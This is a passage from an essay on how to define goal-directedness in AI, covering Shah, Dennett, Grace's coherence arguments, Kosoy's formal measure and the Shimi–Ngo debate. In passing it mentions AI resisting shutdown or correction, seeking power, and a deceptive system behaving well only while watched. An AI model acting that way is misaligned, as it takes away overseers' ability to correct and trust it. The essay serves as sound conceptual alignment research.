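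The reversed game does not test for every goal. Suppose a third player wants to make a row of three and stop O from making one, whatever the rules say about winning. It takes square a under both sets of rules, as the table does. To distinguish the player from the table, we need a change that leaves the player's goal the same, such as closing square a. The player then moves to b to block O, while the table's entry is still a, which is now illegal.

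We can tell two goals apart only in a case where they call for different behaviour. Bennett (1993), in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, made this point about a monkey that gives an alarm call. The monkey may want its companions to believe that there is a leopard nearby, or it may only want them to climb a tree. Evidence for the first goal would have to include occasions when the call is likely to make them believe this but not likely to make them climb. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* gives a harder example, a tennis player who may want to win a match or to win it in under a certain number of minutes. If she always wins quickly, we can't tell from her ordinary matches which goal she has.

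### How accurate must the prediction be?

Shah noticed that "we can predict it by supposing that it has a goal" may mean that the predictions are very accurate. Or it may mean that we know so little about the system that a goal is our best model, even though it is a poor one.

People once explained rain and wind by the purposes of gods, and the complexity of living things by a designer. Understanding natural selection let them make more detailed predictions, such as how long an evolutionary change would take, than they could by assuming that evolution maximises reproductive fitness. Shah's example from AI was OpenAI Five, a team of programs that played the video game Dota 2. A spectator who knew nothing about the programs might expect them to do whatever wins. Someone who knew that they had learned by playing against themselves could predict more accurately that they would probably cope badly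 with tactics they had never met, such as standing still to become invisible.

The difference matters for the argument about AI risk. Accurate predictions would give us some reason to trust a forecast about an AI that doesn't want to be switched off, but if the goal is only our best guess, we should be much less sure of what it implies in an extreme scenario.

Shah considered including the pursuit of power and resources in the definition of goal-directedness, but regarded it as a consequence of goal-directedness. Power is useful for many different goals, so we can't infer a system's goal from its tendency to seek power.

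### Search without a goal, and a goal without search

It would be simpler to say that a system is goal-directed when it searches over possible actions and picks the one that scores best. Shah thought this was often right, but that such a search is neither sufficient nor necessary for goal-directedness.

His example of why optimisation isn't sufficient for goal-directed behaviour is an agent that picks actions beginning with the letter "A". Suppose the delivery robot can *advance*, *stop*, *turn* or *ring*. Its program gives each action 1 point if its name begins with "A" and 0 otherwise, then carries out the action with the most points. So the robot advances whether it is facing an open pavement or a locked door. If an engineer renames the actions *forward*, *stop*, *about-turn* and *ring*, the robot spins on the spot instead, although nothing in the street has changed. The program chooses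 the best option according to an objective, but it isn't trying to bring about any result in the world.

In AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021), Katja Grace wasn't convinced by Shah's usage of "goal-directed", which excludes an agent that always takes the option labelled "A". She saw some appeal in applying the term to anything that pursues goals in the most basic sense. The disagreement is partly about words, but Shah wanted a term for the behaviour that the risk argument predicts, and more money or power wouldn't help that agent choose "A".

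A reader of Shah's post objected that the example depends only on labels, because the scoring rule refers to the program's representation of the actions rather than the actions themselves. The reader compared it to an agent that searches for a good policy by some arbitrary standard, but stops as soon as one of its memory registers happens to contain a certain value, and outputs whatever policy it is considering at that moment. On this view, the definition needs only one small added rule, that the standard of goodness may not depend on names or on parts of the code. The reader then asked for an example of search without goal-directedness that isn't about representation.

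A possible counterexample is a robot that stores three routes and their lengths, which an engineer entered at the factory, and picks the shortest route every morning. Its standard refers to real distances, but it cannot correct the figures. When roadworks close the shortest route, it goes to the barrier, waits until evening, and does the same the next day. Because the figures never change, whatever the robot runs into, "it takes the route with the smallest stored number" predicts everything it does. Saying that it pursues a goal with a false belief adds nothing to that prediction. If this is right, the repair is not enough, and a search also has to draw on information that is updated as the world changes.

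Shah argues that optimisation isn't necessary for goal-directedness, because many people are goal-directed although "there is no goal baked into the brain" that they use to choose actions. This is more convincing as an argument that goal-directedness doesn't need a fixed objective than as an argument that it doesn't need search. A woman on her way to the station may walk most of the way by habit, but when she finds the bridge closed she probably imagines a couple of other routes. In *People use fast, flat goal-directed simulation to reason about novel problems*, Collins, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied how people think about unfamiliar games and found something between a deep search and no search. People may therefore show that goal-directedness needs neither an exhaustive search like minimax nor a single explicit objective, but they still seem to search a little when a situation is new.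 A simple device such as a thermostat is a cleaner test of whether goal-directedness needs search.

### Goals that belong to somebody else

The lookup table plays well because somebody wanted it to. A reader argued that goal-directed behaviour must therefore have gone into creating the table, or even into specifying which table to create. Shah agreed that some goal or desire has to pick out this behaviour from all the possible ones, but said it needn't be inside the AI system or be long-term.

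The reply seems right, and the reversed game helps to show why. If the maker is still around and hears about the new rules, she can run minimax again and replace the table's entries. The maker and the table together will then adapt to successive rule changes, but we shouldn't expect the table to adapt to a change that its maker never hears of.

A system that adapts on someone else's behalf is harder to judge. Shah added a note to his post saying that an agent is not goal-directed itself if its behaviour is goal-directed only because it is looking at some other agent. Suppose the robot's owner sends it to a block of flats in the morning and to a hospital in the afternoon. The flats were never the robot's own goal, since it stopped heading there as soon as she changed her mind. Shah expected such a machine to behave differently from one with a fixed destination. In particular, it might have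 no reason to stop its owner from switching it off if that is what she wants.

Readers were not persuaded. One asked in what sense "do what this other agent likes" is not a goal for an *approval-directed* agent, which chooses whatever action its overseer would approve of most. Excluding it seemed to this reader like an ad hoc exception to an otherwise natural definition, and one that would require more exceptions for the many similar goals, such as doing what is good for a person or what a person will reward.

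Shah later said that he broadly agreed with this reader and would no longer call such an agent "not goal-directed", though he still thought there was an important difference between pursuing one's own goals and pursuing other agents' goals. His own account supports this change of view, because an observer who assumes that the robot's goal is to do what its owner wants can predict where it will go when she names a street it has never visited. The difference between the two kinds of goal may still matter a good deal for safety.

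### The thermostat

A thermostat compares a temperature reading with a setting and switches a boiler on or off, without running any search. Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, still counted it as an intentional system, writing that it turns off the boiler as soon as it comes to believe that the room has reached the desired temperature. For Dennett, being a believer is just being a system whose behaviour one can reliably predict by attributing beliefs and desires to it.

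Dennett called the thermostat a "degenerate" case. One might grant it half a dozen beliefs, such as that the room is too cold or that the boiler is on, and fewer desires. Even that is generous, because the thermostat has no concept of heat or a boiler. The same mechanism could control the water level in a tank or the speed of a train if it were connected to different equipment.

Dennett then imagined improving the device. The new model has an eye to see people huddling and shivering, and an ear so that they can tell it how cold it is. It knows enough geography to conclude that it is probably in a cold place if it learns that it is in Winnipeg in December. It chooses the fuel, buys it from the cheapest reliable dealer and checks the weather stripping. Each addition makes it harder to use the device for anything except keeping a room warm, and gives us more reason to say that its beliefs are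 about heat and about this room. The device also becomes more likely to notice when somebody changes its surroundings, and to respond appropriately. Dennett was asking what makes a belief about one thing rather than another, but the features he added would also help the device pass Shah's test.

An ordinary thermostat passes only part of that test. If somebody opens a window, the boiler runs for longer, and if somebody brings in an electric heater, it runs less, as we would predict from the goal of keeping the room at 65 degrees. But if an electrician mistakenly connects the "on" signal to an air conditioner, the thermostat keeps signalling as the room gets colder. A person who wanted warmth would soon try something else. We can use the goal to predict how the thermostat responds to a change in temperature, but not how it responds when its signal has a different effect on the temperature.

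*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) points out that an observer can credit a broken thermostat with the goal of keeping a room at 20° if its output always does so. Suppose it does this by running the boiler at one constant level, which happens to be right for a closed room. Opening a window would reveal the difference from a working thermostat, because the broken one's output would stay the same while the room cooled.

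Bennett denied that we should attribute wants and thoughts even to a working thermostat. He accepted that it resembles an animal in an abstract way, and that the resemblance is worth pointing out. But he proposed a *unity condition*, under which we may explain behaviour by a goal only if the goal unites episodes that otherwise have nothing in common. A sea creature that waves its tentacles and brings them to its mouth whenever it detects a certain chemical doesn't meet the condition, because one rule linking a stimulus to a movement covers everything it does. An animal that hunts meets it because it seeks food in many ways, in response to many different sights and smells, and these episodes share only the fact that they are the sort of thing that usually gets it food. We can predict that "it will go after that rabbit somehow" without knowing which movements it will make.

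One rule, "close the switch below 65 degrees", covers all of the thermostat's behaviour. Bennett allowed that unity comes in degrees but thought that some things don't qualify at all. He also found passages where Dennett seemed to rely on the same idea, such as one saying that confirming a much too simple mechanical explanation does count against the more elaborate one.

Bennett's unity condition doesn't always agree with Shah's test. No short rule about stimulus and movement covers the thousands of entries in the noughts-and-crosses table, and the best summary is that each is a good move. The table therefore seems to meet Bennett's condition as long as the rules stay the same, although it fails when they change. But Bennett did say that an animal's behaviour in possible environments counts as well as its behaviour in actual ones. If reversed rules are among the possible environments, the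 two tests agree about the table.

### The weak chess player

A beginner at chess wants to win but usually doesn't. The beginner, the board and a strong opponent do not together form an optimising system in Flint's sense, because from most positions the game tends towards the beginner's defeat. Yet we can predict a fair amount from his goal. He will move his king out of check, he will take an unprotected queen if he sees it, and if we tell him that giving checkmate now loses the game, he will try to avoid it.

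We can't expect to predict every move a chess player makes. Dennett observed that a typical position allows very many legal moves, of which perhaps half a dozen are worth considering, so assuming that the player wants to win narrows the field greatly, even when it leaves more than one candidate. With a beginner, we also have to allow for what he overlooks. His mistakes are then evidence of what he knows and how skilled he is, and he may want to win as much as any champion.

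*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) builds this allowance into a measure:

goal-directedness = (actual performance − random performance) ÷ (best performance the agent's abilities allow − random performance)

Suppose that random moves never win against a certain opponent. A beginner who could win 10 games in 100 at his best wins 9, so he scores 9 ÷ 10 = 0.9. A bored expert who could win 80 wins 40, so she scores 0.5. The beginner is more goal-directed, although the expert wins over four times as many games. A score of 0 means that the agent does no better than chance, and a negative score means that it does worse. The agent's abilities have to be estimated separately, and a score above 1 means that they were underestimated.

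A system must still have some minimum competence for its behaviour to reveal its goal. If a player's moves are no better than random, he may badly want to win, but nobody could tell from his play.

### Trees and square roots

The square-root program and the growing tree are cases of the opposite kind. Flint counts both as optimising systems, but it is doubtful how much attributing a goal to them helps us predict what they will do.

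Supposing that the square-root program wants to find the root does very little to help us predict what it will do. We can already predict every estimate exactly from its rule for stepping downhill. Supposing the goal gives us the same forecast where the steps converge and the wrong one where they don't. After the intruder's 4 sent the estimates out of control, a mathematician who wanted the root would take smaller steps, but the program carries on as before.

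A reader of Flint's essay doubted his verdict that a tree is not a goal-directed agent, and thought it irrelevant that no separate part of the tree does the optimising. A tree presumably has to model its surroundings to some extent and make something like decisions. It grows branches towards the light and roots towards water, and it grows and drops its leaves as if it were predicting the seasons. Dennett had similarly advised gardeners in places with late spring storms to plant apple varieties that are "particularly cautious about concluding that it is spring". But he admitted that his examples, which included an electrician's remark that lightning wants to find the best way to ground, contained useful metaphors and perhaps outright frauds.

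Shah's account sets no conditions on a system's parts, so a system doesn't need a separate control centre to be goal-directed. What matters is how well a goal predicts its behaviour. Assigning a tree a goal lets us predict that it will grow around a fence towards the light. This is less helpful in an unusually warm February, when an apple tree may blossom early and lose its flowers to frost. We could say the tree wrongly believed that spring had come, but a rule that it blossoms when warmth follows cold predicts this just as well. A tree responds in more ways than a thermostat does, and if a botanist found that it combined these responses flexibly in conditions new to its species, that would be a reason to put it higher on the scale. On the evidence of leaves, roots and blossom, a tree is at most a weak case of goal-directedness.

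In the table below, "convergence" means that the system and its surroundings together form an optimising system in Flint's sense. The last column applies Shah's account.

| Case | Internal search | Convergence | Goal-directedness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax program for noughts and crosses | Yes | Yes, towards not losing | Yes, if it receives the rules |
| Lookup table for the same game | No | Yes, but only under the rules its maker used | No |
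| Agent that picks actions beginning with "A" | Yes | Not in general | No |
| Robot with fixed route lengths | Yes | Only while its shortest route is open | Hardly |
| Robot that does what its owner wants | Possibly | Yes, towards whatever she currently wants | Yes, on Shah's later view |
| Woman walking to the station | A little, when something changes | Yes | Yes |
| Thermostat, with its boiler and room | No | Yes | Weak and disputed |
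| Weak chess player against a strong one | Some | No | Yes |
| Growing tree | No | Yes | Weak and disputed |
| Square-root program | Borderline | Yes, within limits | Hardly |

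## Limiting what may count as a goal

We can predict every move of a lookup table by supposing that its goal is to follow its list. If that counts as a goal, Shah's account makes the table goal-directed after all, along with everything else that does anything. His account therefore needs some limit on what counts as a goal, but nobody has found one that works in every case.

### Every behaviour is optimal for something

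Suppose a faulty robot is lying on the floor. At each of three steps it either twitches (T) or stays still (S), so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible histories. An observer sees it twitch, stay still and twitch again, and then proposes this utility function:

| History | TTT | TTS | TST | TSS | STT | STS | SST | SSS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utility | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

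The robot did exactly what a perfect maximiser of this function would do, since it got the highest utility available and any other behaviour would have got it nothing. If it had never moved, the observer could have put the 1 under SSS instead. The same method works for any number of actions and steps, and for a rock as well as a robot, so saying that something maximises some utility function rules out no behaviour. If dice decide when the robot twitches, the observer can give all eight histories the same utility, which makes anything the robot does optimal.

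A more general version covers what the system would do as well as what it did. At each step, it gives the system 1 point for taking the action that its policy prescribes after the history so far, and 0 for any other action. One of the researchers who had published this construction pointed out that following the policy does not always earn the most points. Suppose a robot's policy is to twitch at the first step and press its own off switch at the second. Following it earns 2 points. A robot that left the switch alone would lose the second point, but with ten steps still to come it could earn 1 + 0 + 10 = 11. Giving 0 at every step after the robot departs from the policy fixes this.

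The same freedom lets us treat choices that look inconsistent as consistent. If the delivery robot made its circular choices among the park, the road and the canal path on different days, "the park on Monday" and "the park on Wednesday" may be different outcomes, and it is easy to find a ranking of those that fits its choices. In her reply to Shah for AI Impacts, Katja Grace gave the example of someone who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home. These choices need not be inconsistent, because the traveller may have wanted to visit Paris for a bit.

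### What coherence arguments can show

Shah was interested in the construction because of *coherence arguments*, which conclude that a capable agent must act as if it were maximising expected utility. Suppose an agent prefers juice to tea, coffee to juice, and tea to coffee, and will pay a penny for each improvement. Starting with tea, it pays for juice, then for coffee, then for tea, and has spent three pence to get back its original drink. An intelligent agent would presumably notice this and stop.

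A theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern extends the idea to gambles. If an agent's preferences among gambles meet a few conditions, such as never going in a circle, then its choices maximise the expected value of some utility function. Such a function makes the preferences much easier to write down. Comparing the robot's eight histories in pairs takes 8 × 7 ÷ 2 = 28 judgements, whereas eight numbers, one for each history, determine all of those and the preferences among gambles on the histories too. But the theorem does not restrict what the eight numbers can be.

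Some people took such arguments to show that a superintelligent AI would pursue goals, and would be dangerous if those goals were slightly wrong. Shah concluded that this doesn't follow. All behaviour maximises some utility function, but not all behaviour is goal-directed, so we can't infer that an AI has goals merely because we can describe it as maximising expected utility. He also argued that a slightly wrong utility function need not be dangerous. If it mistakenly gives 1 instead of 0 to a history in which Shah stubs his toe, the error won't cause a catastrophe. The worry makes sense when the function is wrong about something broad, such as what people care about, and a function of that sort is already what we would ordinarily call a goal.

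He denied only that mathematics by itself could establish that an AI will have goals. He still expected a program with an explicit utility function to be goal-directed most of the time, because a function that somebody can write into a program must be fairly simple.

One critic thought this missed the point, because training grades an AI on its results and so will weed out a taste for running in circles, even a logically consistent one. That may well be true, but then the conclusion depends on how people train AI, which is not part of the theorem. Another writer imagined a play-money stock market for bratty teenagers who care nothing for the money and only want the prices to show their favourite silly numbers. They would leave easy profits untaken without being inconsistent. Somebody answered that they would soon run out of money, leaving the market to people who trade for profit. This is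 a reasonable prediction about markets, but it holds only if at least one trader cares about money.

Grace objected that Shah's argument is about what is logically possible, when what matters is what is likely. Coherence arguments could make some behaviour more common without ruling any out. She also argued that a system's coherence depends on the preferences and beliefs it actually has, so a system isn't coherent just because an observer can invent a utility function to fit it.

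Grace's example is a bot that buys its owner a gym membership for $5 a week. It upgrades to one with morning classes for $7, then takes a $1 discount for going only in the evenings. It is paying $6 for less than it could have had for $5. The bot may have wanted exactly this series of purchases. But if it prefers better memberships and also prefers to save money, and weighs the two differently each time, it has a reason to change, as do its makers if they are paying. Grace compared two parked cars, each with a couple inside. One couple are enjoying sitting there, while the other can't agree whether to climb a mountain or swim in the sea. Both cars are stationary, but we expect the second to drive off eventually.

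Grace guessed that systems which reform in this way usually become more goal-directed. A creature that trades a red ball for anything between ten and fifteen blue ones will probably settle on a rate of about twelve, and waste less. It probably won't start to want one particular sequence of trades. She said she didn't know how strong the pressure to become coherent is. Humans still aren't coherent after hundreds of thousands of years, and a system with nothing like preferences may not be under that pressure at all.

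The weak point in her reply is the phrase "preferences it really has". When she tried to define an internal preference, she described a tendency to favour certain outcomes across a range of circumstances, which is still behaviour. One reader compared utility to the "health points" of a video game character. Health points are related to health, but a surgeon could not build an artificial liver by trying to maximise them.

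Shah and Grace agreed on a good deal. AI Impacts' summary from the following month, *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?*, accepts that coherence is consistent with any behaviour. In discussion, Shah accepted that coherence arguments give a system with weak goals a reason to acquire stronger ones. He doubted the earlier step, from being intelligent to having any goals at all. To assess that step, we need to know what counts as a goal.

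### Goals about the world

An obvious limit is that a goal must be about the world, not the system's own output. This excludes goals such as "twitch, stay still, twitch" and picking actions that begin with "A".

Unfortunately, this restriction also excludes a dancer who wants to perform a difficult step perfectly. Her goal is about her own movements, yet she will practise for months, rest a sore ankle and ask for a better floor. Similarly, a robot that was trying to go on twitching would look after its battery, while one whose motors were driven by random numbers would not. The deciding factor seems to be whether a system does anything to secure the result, even if that result is one of its own movements.

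The limit also allows too many goals. For example, the observer can assign 1 to the exact pattern of scuffs that the robot's twitching left on the floor and 0 to every other pattern. This is a goal about the world, and the robot has achieved it perfectly.

We could be stricter and allow only goals about the state of the world at a given moment, regardless of how it got that way. This makes the theorem less empty, because we can no longer explain an agent's circular trades by saying that it likes the series of trades itself. But people also care about how things come about. A chess player who wants to win without cheating isn't satisfied with a winning position if she moved a piece while her opponent was out of the room. Shah thought that functions of momentary states couldn't capture everything of interest, and saw no reason to assume that an AI's utility function would be of this kind.

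### Goals with short descriptions

The scuff marks seem a bad candidate for a goal partly because specifying them would take so long. According to *Consequentialists*, the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem is empty because it doesn't require a utility function to be simple.

Suppose a robot makes 1,000 moves, each left or right. If the moves are arbitrary, listing them takes about 1,000 bits, one for each move. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible lists but fewer than 2⁹⁹⁰ descriptions shorter than 990 bits, so fewer than one list in a thousand has a description that short. The goal "reach the door" takes 112 bits to write, at the usual 8 bits for each of its 14 characters.

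The comparison isn't quite fair, because nobody can work out the moves from the phrase alone. That also takes a map, a definition of "door" and a planning method. Suppose the observer already has the map, and the definition and planning method take 5,000 bits. For a single trip, listing the moves takes fewer bits than giving the phrase, definition and planning method (1,000 against 5,112). For ten trips through different mazes, the lists take 10,000 bits, while the other description still takes 5,112. (If several routes are equally good, specifying which one the robot chose takes a few more bits.) A goal is therefore worth stating when it covers many situations, which fits Shah's emphasis on new situations.

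*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* accepts Shah's argument as "technically sound" but argues that he missed a connection between maximising utility and being goal-directed. Any system can be modelled as maximising utility, but this is the best model for only a minority of systems, and those tend to look goal-directed. Shah replied by repeating his worry that a goal may be the best model only because we know so little about the system.

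Requiring goals to have short descriptions doesn't exclude enough. "Always choose A" is a very short description, but Shah wouldn't call a system that follows it goal-directed. The requirement may also exclude too much, since Shah wanted "human well-being" to count as a goal, and nobody has defined it briefly.

The length of a description also depends on the language. In a language where "zib" means one particular list of 1,000 moves, "do zib" is a very short description of that list. But a translation into another language would have to include the definition of "zib", and changing languages can alter a length by no more than it takes to translate between them. This fixed amount matters little when descriptions are very long, but it can reverse the result when they are as short as most of the ones that interest us.

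### Goals that actions can affect

Another proposal is that something can be a system's goal only if the system's actions can affect whether it is achieved. On this view, a rock does not have the goal of lying still, because it cannot do anything else. An agent indifferent between all outcomes has no goal either, because nothing it does changes how well off it is.

Goals that pass can still be very odd. Imagine a man who writes his bank balance in pounds as a fraction in its lowest terms and wants the denominator to be as large as possible. He prefers £5/9 to £3/4, and doesn't mind whether he has £5/9 or £1/9. We can still predict that if he has £5/9 and must multiply it by either 1/2 or 1/7, he will choose 1/7, because that gives a denominator of 63 rather than 18.

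This limit doesn't exclude the twitching robot's goal, however. One wrong twitch reduces its utility from 1 to 0, so its actions affect whether it succeeds. The proposal's author regarded the condition as necessary but not sufficient for a utility function to restrict behaviour.

Even as a necessary condition it is problematic, because people can be wrong about what they affect. Someone who performs a dance to bring rain is pursuing a goal. He may dance for longer when the drought is worse and stop when the rain comes. The dance makes no difference to the weather, so we can explain his dancing only by what he thinks it does.

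### Goals in the system's own concepts

In *AGI safety from first principles*, Richard Ngo proposes that we treat an agent's goals as made out of whatever concepts the agent has, rather than as utility functions over states of the world. These concepts may refer to outcomes, to rules such as never lying, or to the agent's own thoughts. The proposal easily handles the rain dancer, who has concepts of rain and of the dance, and the dancer on stage, who has a concept of the step she wants to perform. The faulty robot has no concept of the history "twitch, stay still, twitch", so this can't be its goal, even though it is what happened.

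This limit handles intuitive cases better than the others do, but it is by far the hardest to apply, because nobody has a good account of what a concept is or a reliable way of finding one inside a machine. An earlier generation of AI researchers tried to write down concepts as logical symbols, with little success. Until there is a better method, anyone who wants to know whether a system has a certain goal will often have to guess its concepts from its behaviour, and two observers may guess differently.

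### Kosoy's definition

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on a mathematical theory of intelligent agents, proposed a definition that uses only behaviour but is meant to exclude contrived goals. It compares the length of the goal's description with the length of the description of any policy that would serve the goal as well as the agent's behaviour does.

A policy π has goal-directed intelligence of at least *g*, where *g* is a positive number, if there are a utility function U and a prior ζ for which the following holds for every policy π′:

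if E(U, π′) ≥ E(U, π), then C(π′) ≥ D(ζ₀‖ζ) + C(U) + g

- The *prior* ζ says how probable each possible world is before the agent has observed anything.
- E(U, π) is the expected utility of following π, using the probabilities in ζ.
- C measures complexity. In the simplest version, it is the length in bits of the shortest program that does the job.
- D(ζ₀‖ζ) is a charge for the prior. It measures how far ζ departs from a default prior, ζ₀, which gives more weight to simpler worlds. If ζ gives no chance at all to something that ζ₀ considers possible, the charge is infinite.

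Every policy that does at least as well as this one must take at least *g* more bits to describe than the goal and the prior together.

Suppose the goal of the robot with 1,000 arbitrary moves is to make exactly those moves. Describing this goal takes about 1,000 bits, because it contains the list of moves. A policy that does as well as the robot needs no more than about 1,000 bits, because the robot's own policy is that long. This leaves nothing for *g*, so the robot gets no credit for this goal. "Always choose A" fails in the same way, since the goal is as long as the policy.

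Suppose another robot can reach the door in many different mazes, and no program shorter than 5,000 bits does this as well. If the goal takes 112 bits and the penalty for the prior is 300 bits, then *g* can be as high as 5,000 − 412 = 4,588.

The definition compares the policy with every policy that does as well because a policy may be complicated even when what it achieves is easy. A robot might go down a straight corridor to the door while flashing its lights in an arbitrary pattern of 1,000 flashes. Its policy is long, but "go forward" gets it to the door just as well and takes perhaps 20 bits to describe, so the flashing adds nothing to *g*.

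An obvious way to cheat is to use the program "Try every policy and use the best one for this goal", which is only slightly longer than the goal itself and does as well as any policy can. Kosoy therefore proposed a version of C that also counts computing time and memory. It uses the logarithm of the time, so searching through all 2¹⁰⁰⁰ lists of 1,000 moves adds about as much to C as storing one list. She later found that the definition also makes sense with program length alone. The default prior covers every world that a computer could simulate, but no computer can calculate the prior, so the short program that tries everything can't always run.

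The definition has the useful property that changing the programming language alters *g* only by a fixed amount. Kosoy's *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023) replaces this definition with a related measure, based on the interpretation of a policy that best combines success at the goal with a simple goal and prior. She described the result as roughly the number of bits in a policy's description that contribute to its agency.

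A comment on *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* raised the worry that some very agentic programs would score low, because explicit optimisation methods are short. The original definition seems open to the same objection. A minimax program for noughts and crosses is a few lines long and runs quickly, so *g* can't be large, even though the program is a very clear case of trying to win. The value of *g* may be better understood as measuring how much clever work a goal requires than how goal-directed the system is.

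It is also unclear whether the definition picks out a single goal. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann argued that nobody can work out a system's utility function from its behaviour alone, partly because a contrived function always fits. Kosoy thinks the penalty for complexity solves this problem, at least for highly agentic systems, though she accepts that there is no right way to assign a utility function to a rock. She conjectured that if the same ideal policy is optimal for two utility functions, they must be nearly equivalent. The conjecture is false as she stated it, but another version may be true.

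### Alice and the button

Mistaken agents are harder for a definition to handle. In the discussion of *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization*, Alice has a button that destroys paintings, but she has good reason to believe that it makes them. We want a definition under which she is trying to make paintings, and we won't get one if we calculate expected utility from what the button actually does.

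The prior in Kosoy's definition helps here. For simplicity, suppose there are only two possible worlds. Alice gets the same assurances in both, but the button makes a painting in the first and destroys one in the second. Assurances this thorough are usually true, so the default prior gives the first world a probability of 0.99. Pressing the button gains an expected 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98 paintings, so it is the right policy for someone who wants more paintings.

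The hostile interpretation is still possible, but it carries a larger penalty. To make pressing the button equally good for a painting-hater, we have to reverse the probabilities, so that the button destroys paintings with probability 0.99. The penalty for departing that far from the default prior is 0.98 × log₂ 99, or about 6.5 bits. "More paintings" and "fewer paintings" are about equally long, so the friendly interpretation has a lower total by about 6.5 bits.

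Neither interpretation scores highly if Alice only presses the button, because a brick resting on it would do the same. We learn more by asking what she would do given other evidence. Suppose that, if told the button destroys paintings, she would leave it alone and look for one that makes them. Her policy is then richer, and the goal "more paintings" explains all of it. But someone who hates paintings and believes the opposite of whatever people tell her would make all the same choices, and only the penalty for this strange prior counts against interpreting Alice that way.

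Some people do have strange priors. Suppose Beth grew up among liars, hates paintings, and presses the button because she assumes the assurances are false. If we assume the default prior, she seems to love paintings. The commenter who invented Alice saw that if we use one fixed prior for everybody, any agent with a different prior will look silly to us. The alternative is to find out what the agent herself expects, in terms of her own concepts, but then we face the problem that Ngo's proposal left unsolved.

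## Deciding whether behaviour, inner workings or the observer settles it

Alice and Beth press the same button, Alice to make paintings and Beth to destroy them. If two observers disagree about which woman wants more paintings, they could try to find out what each would do in other situations, such as after learning how the button really works. They might instead ask what is going on in each woman's head. Or they might decide that there is no further fact to find, and that we call something goal-directed when that is the most useful description for us. Writers on AI have defended all three answers. A *behavioural account* defines goal-directedness by what a system does or would do, and a *structural account* defines it by how the system works inside.

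### The argument for behaviour

In 2020 the AI safety researcher Adam Shimi argued that goal-directedness depends only on behaviour. On his view, two systems that would act the same way in every possible situation are equally goal-directed, even if one contains a big lookup table and the other a little man who thinks. Nobody can watch a system in every situation, so an engineer usually has to study its insides to work out how it would behave. Shimi accepted this as a way of finding out how goal-directed a system is, but thought the definition should not mention the system's insides.

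Shimi started from what people want the concept of goal-directedness for. Shah had asked whether powerful AI must be goal-directed, and whether less goal-directed AI would be safer. How safe and useful an AI is depends only on what it does. Shimi inferred that goal-directedness should also depend only on what an AI does, since otherwise two equally safe and useful systems could differ in goal-directedness, and we couldn't use it to predict safety or usefulness.

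A critic replied that the inference is invalid, because a property we use to predict something can depend on factors that don't affect the thing we're predicting. For example, whether a van fits under a low bridge depends on its height and not on its colour. If the post office buys only low red vans, we can predict that any post office van will fit. But a low blue van would not belong to the post office, so belonging to the post office depends on more than height. The critic thought that goal-directedness causes behaviour, and so may likewise be more than the behaviour it causes.

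Shimi's inference also assumes that different levels of goal-directedness always go with different levels of safety or usefulness. The critic rejected this too, because an AI could be dangerous in the way nuclear weapons are, by making large, irreversible changes too quickly for anyone to stop. Richard Ngo compared goal-directedness to anger, which helps us predict whether somebody is safe to be near. But one angry person may start a fight while another, equally angry but tired, goes to bed.

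Shimi accepted that his argument probably failed but kept its conclusion. If a man would act exactly the same way in all circumstances whether he was angry or only pretending, the difference wouldn't matter to someone who just wants to know whether he will throw a punch. That seems right for predicting behaviour, but it is less convincing for people who want the concept of goal-directedness for another purpose. The critic cared about the concept mainly because humans have goals, and we can't ask whether an AI does what people want without some account of what wanting is.

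Shimi's later restatement, *Goal-Directedness and Behavior, Redux*, makes a weaker claim. It argues that people who worry about goal-directed AI have in mind a range of behaviours, such as resisting correction. Even someone who prefers a structural definition would have to choose a structure that produces those behaviours, so describing them helps with either kind of definition. Shimi also denies being a behaviourist in the sense of someone who does without mental states altogether. Like Dennett, he attributes beliefs and desires to a system based on its behaviour and circumstances.

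### Infinite tables and fast rockets

If a lookup table behaved exactly like a planner in every situation, Shimi would call it as goal-directed as the planner, while anyone who thinks goal-directedness requires planning would deny that it was goal-directed.

Ngo thought this case was too remote from reality to shape our concepts. The table would have to be infinite, and he did not see how anyone could build two generally intelligent systems that behaved alike without doing basically the same thinking. He compared using the case to telling a rocket builder, who needs the engine to be longer than a door handle, that both would have the same length at the speed of light, so the builder needs a concept of length that still works at that speed.

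The physics makes the comparison better than it first looks. An object that passes us at 99% of the speed of light measures about 14% of its usual length in the direction of travel. A 4-metre engine would measure about 56 centimetres and a 10-centimetre handle about 1.4 centimetres, so the engine would still be forty times as long as the handle. This ratio is the same at every speed below the speed of light, and the difference in length disappears only at the speed of light itself, which neither object can reach. Similarly, Ngo expects a difference in thinking to show up in the behaviour of any generally intelligent systems that somebody could build.

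The number of entries a lookup table would need supports him. A table for adding two ten-digit numbers needs about 10²⁰ entries, while a program that adds them takes a few lines. *Ruling Out Lookup Tables* points out that even the most efficiently encoded table grows with the number of entries, so it eventually takes a longer program than computing the answers would. There are 27¹⁰⁰, or about 10¹⁴³, possible 100-character messages using 26 letters and a space, while the observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms. Any real table would therefore lack entries for nearly all of these messages, and would respond to them differently from a system that works out its replies.

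This reply doesn't cover narrow systems. The table for noughts and crosses is small, and it matches the minimax program perfectly while the rules stay the same. Nor does the reply refute Shimi, because if general systems that behave alike must also think alike, the behavioural and structural accounts will classify every real general system the same way. The remaining disagreement is over whether we learn more about what a system will do by watching it or by looking inside.

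### Looking inside

Ngo used AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, as an example of why watching behaviour is not enough. The full program searches through many possible games, but its network for judging positions is still very good at Go without the search. An observer would find it hard to tell from their play that the two work differently, but knowing that only the full program searches helps to predict what each will do in a position that nobody has seen it play. Ngo also argued that researchers could not yet observe the advanced AI that worried them, that a deceptive system might behave well while people were watching, and that anyone who built a dangerous system would need to know how training had produced its goals to change the training.

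In *Bottle caps aren't optimisers*, Filan wanted a definition of optimisation that people could apply to a program's source code before running it, partly to help them avoid running optimisers. He worried that engineers might train one without realising it. In a later review, he described agency as "a mechanical fact about the workings of a system", but he knew of nobody who had developed the definition he had asked for.

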